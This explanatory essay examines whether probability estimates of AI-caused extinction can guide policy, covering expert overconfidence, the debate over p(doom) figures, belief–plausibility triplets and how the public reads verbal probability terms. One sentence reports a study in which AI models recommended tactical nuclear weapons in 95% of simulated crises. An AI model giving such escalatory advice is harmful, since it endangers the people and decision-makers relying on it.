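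People are also overconfident in real forecasts. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from finance executives for *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013). The ranges that executives were 80% confident in contained the actual return only 36% of the time.

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a study of 284 experts who made about 28,000 forecasts over roughly two decades. Events they had called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and events they had called certain failed to happen about 25% of the time. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, were more accurate than most experts. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

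Feedback reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students for ranges that should miss the true value only 2% of the time. The ranges missed about a third of the time at first, and about a fifth after the students had seen their results. In a later forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped run, less than an hour of training in methods such as starting from past frequencies made political forecasts roughly 10% more accurate. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says this research showed that ordinary people could match experts in some fields, and perhaps beat them.

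These results are a good reason to distrust anyone who claims near-certainty about AI, whether they put the risk of extinction at one in a million or at 99%, given how often Tetlock's experts were wrong when they called an event "impossible" or "certain". But the 15% figure can't be used to correct extinction forecasts. Tetlock's experts were judging events such as changes of government, which happen regularly somewhere in the world, while most predictions of human extinction have had no such precedent.

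The experiments with ranges are even harder to apply. Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin found in 2004 that people were much less overconfident when judging the probability that a given range contained the answer than when producing the range themselves. Giving a probability of extinction is closer to the first task. The experiments also can't show whether a middling figure such as 10% is too high or too low.

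The benefits of training may not carry over either. A forecaster who has learned to start from past frequencies still has to choose whether to start from the hundred harmless inventions or the dozen replaced species, and she will never get feedback on her answer. Training could help her with intermediate questions, such as how quickly AI will improve.

### What people gain from a stated number

Karger defends the existing estimates as a way to find out where people disagree, but he doesn't claim that they are accurate. He says that researchers don't know how to obtain good forecasts of unlikely events, and that experts and superforecasters might both be wrong. Politicians who hold hearings on AI already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but they seldom say how large they think it is. Once estimates are published, a person can say that hers is higher and explain what she thinks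 the others have missed.

In an eight-week debate between sceptical and worried forecasters, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. Without these figures, each side could have assumed that the other expected AI to have very different abilities.

Karger also compares his work with surveys of professional economists, who have been forecasting inflation since the 1960s. Both can show how opinions change over time. But governments publish inflation figures regularly, so the economists' surveys build up a record of how accurate their forecasts were, which extinction forecasts can't do.

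Alexander argues that numbers are clearer than the alternatives. If a team of engineers thinks a Mars landing by 2050 is unlikely, space agencies would want to know whether that means 5% or 25%, because they might plan differently. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people interpret the same number very differently. They cite Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if that person's p(doom) were about a thousandth of Khan's.

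This example supports Alexander at least as much as it supports them. Khan's word "optimist" was misleading, and her number showed how far her idea of optimism was from theirs. Their answer also implies that an optimist would put the risk at around 0.015%, so they have a rough idea of what a low estimate would be, even though they refuse to endorse one.

Alexander is less convincing on what to say when someone knows nothing. He thinks the probability should then be 50%, and that anyone who gives a lower figure for extinction must be relying on other knowledge, such as the fact that most technologies don't destroy the world. The podcast episode *contra scott alexander on probability* disputes all five of his arguments for such probabilities, and attacks this rule in particular. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. If the outcomes are extinction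 and survival, extinction gets 50%, but if survival is split into freedom and permanent loss of control, extinction gets only a third.

Alexander himself makes the same objection when other people count scenarios. In the starship example, he denies that the aliens have only a 1% chance of killing everyone just because that is one of a hundred stories about them. The stories aren't equally likely or equally detailed, and neither are extinction and survival.

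*We're all going to die?* (2026), an essay by a political scientist, takes a position between the two sides. He accepts a percentage for an existential threat as long as everyone understands that it expresses someone's confidence and isn't like the odds in a lottery. Valentine doubts that most listeners understand this when an AI researcher gives the number. Alexander thinks that anyone who cares how much evidence lies behind a figure can ask, but a newspaper reader can't question the researcher.

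### Justifying the cost to people who disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think forecasters mean to mislead anyone. They don't object to academic research on extinction forecasts, and they think such forecasts may help companies make decisions. They also favour forecasting on other AI questions, and Narayanan advises the expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2025. They think people who predict AI milestones or economic effects can build a track record if the questions are well defined. They agreed with a 96% forecast on the site Metaculus that AI would match humans by 2040, but only because the question defined matching humans as doing well in graduate-level exams, which they thought mattered little for policy.

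Narayanan and Kapoor object to using extinction forecasts in public policy partly on grounds of political legitimacy. They hold that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, the people harmed by the ban are entitled to an explanation, but the government would have no method to justify using an estimate of 10% instead of 0.01%.

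The choice of estimate matters a great deal when the possible harm is large. With 8 billion lives at stake, a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% risk to 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that an estimate of even 1%, which nobody can defend, could seem to justify stopping AI development altogether.

In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) accept this kind of calculation for pandemics. They cite a 2019 report which estimated that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. Past pandemics provide evidence for such an estimate. Governments still ignored most of the report's advice, so a well-supported estimate may not be enough to make them act.

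One reply to the demand for justification is that AI companies are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it. Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that those "carrying most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions", and likened the decision-makers to bankers in the 2008 financial crisis. A reasonable person can reject the belief that AI is safe as well as the belief that it is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the state must justify using its power but not leaving people alone. But states already restrict activities that endanger others without a reliable estimate of the total risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, kept regulating reactors after it stopped relying on Rasmussen's overall figure in 1979.

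A reader who commented under the 2024 essay raised another objection. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and the reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to argue the point later. The following year they set out their general view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. The comparison may be a good one, but choosing it also requires judgement about which past cases AI resembles.

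A second commenter pointed out that lawmakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't measure. For an asteroid, scientists can estimate the danger if nobody acts and then the effect of trying to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product people want. Someone who gives a 10% estimate could be assuming a great deal of future safety work or very little.

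Even an accurate forecast can leave out what a decision depends on. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but hadn't thought seriously about whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government with a perfect estimate of extinction risk would still need to know, for example, whether the danger came from openly released models or from systems that companies keep to themselves.

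### Where the disagreement remains

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. They say better evidence could change their view of AI forecasts, though they don't expect such evidence soon. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI less firmly than probabilities about elections. Karger, Narayanan and Kapoor all want forecasters to explain their reasoning, because a policymaker can do little with what Karger calls a "black box number".

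They differ more over surveys. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to ignore averages from polls of researchers. Alexander (2026) uses the latest AI Impacts survey in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* to answer the claim that AI companies invented the danger for profit. Most respondents were academics, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. This is a fair use of the survey, because the claim is about what researchers believe. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the warnings are sincere but consider them wrong.

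Both sides could support a measure that would be worthwhile at any level of risk, such as better preparation for pandemics. They would disagree about a limit on AI development that was worthwhile only if the risk of extinction was above 1%. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, the government shouldn't impose that limit until someone can justify an estimate above 1% to the people the limit would burden. By Alexander's reasoning, a government that refuses the limit is acting as if the risk were below 1%, and it can't justify that estimate either.

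## Ways to state the uncertainty without a single number

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, want governments to disregard experts' percentages. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a senior fellow at Georgetown's policy centre CSET, advises policymakers to keep asking experts how likely a catastrophe is. He says they should also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The last two answers don't have to add up to 100%, and any shortfall shows how much the expert doesn't know.

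### A die with three unseen sides

In Lohn's main example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. The other three could have anything on them.

At least one of the six sides has a star, so the probability of a star is at least 1/6, or about 17%. Two sides have no star, so the probability is at most 4/6, or about 67%. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the upper one Plausibility. A person who had to give a single probability might reason that a third of the visible sides have stars and answer 1/3. Someone who had examined all six sides and counted two stars would also answer 1/3, so a listener couldn't tell from the number which of them had seen every side.

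The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from ignorance, and looking at the other sides would close it. Lohn thinks most uncertainty about AI catastrophe is of this kind. He cites a study in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. These crises were set around 1960, between two rival powers. The 95% figure doesn't measure how closely a modern crisis would resemble them or how far leaders would follow an AI's advice.

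To record an expert's ignorance, Lohn uses a "confidence triplet", written [C, N, I]. C is her certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is her certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], and the other measures follow from it:

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = 1 − N, which equals C + I
- Probability = C/(C + N)

An analyst can ask an expert for C and N directly. If the expert has already given a probability, the analyst needs to ask only one more question, such as what fraction of the necessary information she has. Suppose she says 10% and thinks she has half the information. Her triplet is [0.05, 0.45, 0.5], with a Belief of 5% and a Plausibility of 55%. If she has only a tenth of the information, the same 10% gives a Belief of 1% and a Plausibility of 91%. The weakness of this method is that it is hard for an expert to know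 what share of the relevant facts she is missing.

Lohn applies this to the worried forecasters in the eight-week debate, who began with a median of 25%. An estimate of 25% could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], if the forecaster thinks she knows everything relevant and finds catastrophe fairly unlikely. It could also mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], if she has almost no evidence either way, which makes catastrophe 99.7% plausible for her. A government would have much more reason to pay for research in the second case.

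The sceptics in that debate began at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both sides could have had the same Belief, 0.05%, if the sceptics' triplet was [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's was [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then have disagreed only about the evidence that people are safe. Nobody asked the forecasters the questions that would have settled whether this was the case, but Lohn doesn't think it was, because the worried group also had positive reasons for concern, such as the extinctions that humans have caused.

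The formula for probability also assumes that stars are as common on the unseen sides of the die as on the seen ones. If each unseen side instead had an even chance of a star, the probability would be 5/12, or 42%. For the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the formula gives 25%, while splitting the ignorance evenly gives almost 50%. When ignorance is this large, the single probability depends almost entirely on the rule for dividing it up.

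### Combining two experts

Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. An analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

In an example with two experts, one assigns 15% to catastrophe and the other 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent pure ignorance, the experts don't conflict. Their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, and the Plausibility is 100%. If the remainders instead represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the conflict is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20, or 29%. The experts' agreement is 3% on catastrophe and 68% on safety. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives a Belief in catastrophe of 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

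The analyst may also trust each expert only partly. At 30% reliability, she multiplies the expert's C and N by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance.

| Meaning of the remainder, and method of combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, either rule | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of safety, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of safety, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of safety, 30% reliability, Dempster's rule | 7.8% | 58% |
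| Certainty of safety, 30% reliability, logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The calculations in the first four rows treat the experts' evidence as independent. Logarithmic pooling, which takes a geometric average of their triplets, is meant for experts who have judged the same evidence. It suits AI better because most people in the field have read the same arguments, which the calculation behind the 32% in the first row would count twice.

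Two statements of certainty have produced Beliefs from 3% to 32%, depending on the analyst's choices. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming and warns that the rules can give paradoxical results. In a famous example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. Dempster's rule then gives the tumour a Belief of 100%, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible.

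Lohn recommends Belief and Plausibility mainly as a clearer way to describe risk, and doesn't claim that they are more accurate than probabilities. Both approaches are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and experts have had less practice with Belief and Plausibility. Plausibility could easily mislead the public, though. Someone who knows nothing about a danger has to give it a Plausibility of 100%, and a headline with that figure would sound like a prediction. Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policy, but a government would then be treating ignorance as evidence of danger.

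### When a rough figure is enough

How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. If a measure would prevent a loss, its expected benefit is the probability of the loss times the size of the loss. The measure is therefore worth taking when that probability is greater than the measure's cost divided by the size of the loss.

Given the evidence, a ticket that pays $6 if Lohn's die lands on a star is worth between $1 and $4. Whatever is on the hidden sides, a buyer should accept it at 50 cents and refuse it at $5. The buyer needs to know more only if the price falls within that range, such as $2.50.

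Suppose one expert puts the probability of a $1 trillion AI disaster at 2% and another puts it at 17%. A $1 billion safeguard that would prevent the disaster is worth its cost if the probability is above 0.1%, so both experts should support it, even though one estimate is more than eight times the other. If the safeguard costs $50 billion, the threshold rises to 5%, and only the second expert should support it. Aryeh Englander made the same point in his comment on Marcus's essay.

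Few safeguards would remove a risk completely. If these two each removed only a tenth of the risk, their thresholds would be ten times higher, at 1% and 50%. Both experts should then support the cheap safeguard and reject the expensive one, so their disagreement about the risk would not affect either decision. It would be more useful to find out whether the expensive safeguard removes only a tenth of the risk than to resolve that disagreement.

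For extinction, the difficult part is valuing the loss. At $10 million per life, roughly the value US agencies use to judge safety rules, 8 billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion. A $100 billion measure that removed a tenth of the risk would then be worth its cost if the probability of extinction were above one in 80,000. At $1 million per life, the threshold is one in 8,000. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is far above both thresholds, while David Thorstad's 0.00002% is far below them.

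But some people would count the future generations who would never be born, which could make the loss from extinction millions of times larger and justify almost any expense at almost any probability. Others reject putting a price on extinction at all. People also disagree about how much harm slowing AI would do, since it might delay medical discoveries that would save lives.

A very wide range may not help anyone decide what to do. If an expert says the risk is between 0.01% and 60%, most of the thresholds people argue about fall within that range. A government could act on the upper end, which would justify restricting almost any new technology that nobody understands well, or on the lower end, which would mean waiting for strong evidence of danger. It could also pick a figure in the middle, but that returns it to a single number. Funding research to narrow the range is often better, provided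 the results would arrive in time.

### Ranges and defined words

Lohn considers a range or a full probability distribution better than a single figure, but he objects that a distribution must have a specific shape, which analysts can rarely justify. Ranges also need labels explaining what they represent, because a reader who saw only the numbers could easily confuse different kinds of range. Carlsmith's 1–10% reflected his changing mood, his 1–40% came from trying low and high inputs, and the 0–70% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey showed disagreement among respondents.

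Other fields express uncertainty in words that have official probability ranges. The table compares the scales that the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and US intelligence agencies use.

| Term (US version in brackets where it differs) | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (almost certainly) | Over 99% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 80–95% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 55–80% |
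| About as likely as not (roughly even chance) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (almost no chance) | Under 1% | 1–5% |

The same word can mean different things on different scales. A 15% risk is "unlikely" to the IPCC and "very unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, NATO's "likely" runs from 60% to 90%, while the European Food Safety Authority's starts at 66%.

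Neither scale in the table suits very small risks. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction by AI at 0.38% by 2100 and 0.0001% by the end of 2030. Both figures are "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, although the first is 3,800 times the second. The American scale goes no lower than 1%. Even so, a defined term gives readers more information than an AI company's "very low", which has no published range.

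### How people read "unlikely"

Official definitions help only if readers use them. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what range of probabilities its writers had meant. Only 4.6% of those who didn't see the official scale, and 7.5% of those who could consult it at any time, gave a range for "very unlikely" that fell entirely within the official one. This test is strict, since an answer of 5–11% would fail, but about half of each group gave ranges entirely outside the official one. Some of the sentences were also confusing, such as one that said it was very unlikely that heat waves would not continue to become more frequent.

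The problem extends beyond American volunteers. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a later study with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. For an unlikely catastrophe, this would make the risk sound larger than the expert meant.

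Printing the numbers next to probability words conveys their official meaning much better than putting the numbers in a separate table. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues gave 924 people, about half of them Australian, sentences from US intelligence reports and measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one.

| What readers saw | Average overlap |
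|---|---|
| Words only | 32% |
| Words with a link to the official table | 39% |
| Words with the range in brackets | 66% |

Fewer than half of the people with the link opened it. "Unlikely" had the lowest agreement of the four terms tested, and readers varied more on "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than on "likely" and "very likely". This is a problem for anyone describing the probability of a catastrophe, because they would most often need the two negative terms.

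The words may not be necessary. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* reports an experiment in which 1,202 people read an intelligence assessment that used NATO's probability terms, their numerical ranges, or both. Readers understood it better with the ranges, with or without the terms, than with the terms alone. Budescu would keep the words but always add a range, and let authors narrow it when they have good evidence, as in "likely (65–75%)". He would also move the official boundaries closer to how people ordinarily use the words. In a reanalysis of British and Australian answers, this raised agreement from 26% to about 40%, which is still low.

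### Whether a range costs trust

Experts may worry that giving a range makes them look ignorant. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested how stating uncertainty affects public trust in five experiments with 5,780 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, some participants read only that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed people, some also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and some read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

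The table gives the average effects, in standard deviations, across the four online experiments. By the usual convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Added to the figure | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A statement that the figure is uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a numerical range barely affected trust in the source, but a vague statement of uncertainty reduced trust in both the number and the people who produced it. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers on the BBC News website saw different versions of a real article. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% had no significant effect on trust in either the figure or the statisticians.

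A catastrophe estimate is a forecast, and people may react differently to uncertainty about the future than to uncertainty about the present. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries about Covid hospital admissions. Giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the source. The researchers then tested 2,309 British people, some of whom read a forecast of 591 deaths a day. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 did not significantly reduce trust in the forecast or in the people who made it. They also cite a study in which a range around forecast Covid deaths reduced people's trust in scientists.

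On balance, an expert has little reason to hide a range for fear of losing trust. But the upper end of the widest range in these Covid studies was only about three times the lower end, compared with about forty times for Carlsmith's 1–40%. The Covid figures also came from data and established models. Readers might trust an expert less, perhaps rightly, if her range showed that she had hardly narrowed the question down.

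### Confidence ratings and scenarios

The IPCC can also rate confidence separately from likelihood, on a scale from very low to very high. The rating depends on how good the evidence is and how much the experts agree. It corresponds to Frank Knight's second judgement, about how reliable an estimate is. An expert could say with very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and with low confidence that an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening.

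An expert can add a "low confidence" rating to a 10% estimate to show that it is less well founded than the odds of a coin toss. But readers can't tell from the rating whether she would also accept 1% or 40%, so they can't check her estimate against a decision threshold. A range is more useful for that check, though the rating is better for explaining why the range is wide.

Another approach is to describe several possible futures before asking how likely any of them is. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, takes this approach. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that AI needs it because nobody can list all the relevant events, let alone give them probabilities. It proposes alternating between describing plausible catastrophes and estimating their losses and probabilities.

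A government can use scenarios to look for measures that would help in most of them. Protecting AI models from theft, for instance, could be useful whether progress is slow or fast. Scenarios without probabilities are less helpful for deciding how much to spend, because a measure that works only in a very unlikely future may look as valuable as one that works in a likely future. A detailed story can also make an event seem more probable than it is. Naming loss of control seems to have had this effect in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

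The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel combined the two approaches by making separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. A reader who expects rapid progress can use the second forecast without accepting the panel's view of how likely rapid progress is.

### Holding an expert to a range

Experts can also use ranges to avoid being wrong. An expert who says "somewhere between 1% and 60%" can claim to have been right almost regardless of what happens. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for stating probabilities partly because they show over time who predicts AI progress well.

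Statisticians can score ranges too, at least for quantities. If a range is meant to contain the true value 80% of the time, its score is its width plus ten times the distance by which it missed. Lower scores are better, so the rule penalises both vagueness and unjustified precision. Suppose one analyst forecasts that AI-assisted cyberattacks will cost $10–50 billion next year, and another says $0–200 billion. If the cost is $55 billion, the first analyst scores 40 + 10 × 5, or 90, and the second scores 200 for the width alone. If the cost is $100 billion, the first scores 540 and the second still scores 200.

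A range of probabilities for a single event is harder to score, because the event either happens or doesn't. A scorer could collect a hundred events to which an expert gave 2–17% and check whether between 2 and 17 of them happened. But an expert who always said 0–100% would pass every such test. The scorer would have to penalize wide ranges, and there is no obvious way to decide how large the penalty should be. So for ordinary forecasts, a single probability makes an expert easier to judge.

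An expert's range for the probability of extinction can't be scored against comparable cases, because there are none, but people can still challenge it in argument. An expert who says 2–17% has rejected both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the 77% or more that Nate Soares gave, so people who hold those views can ask her what they have missed.
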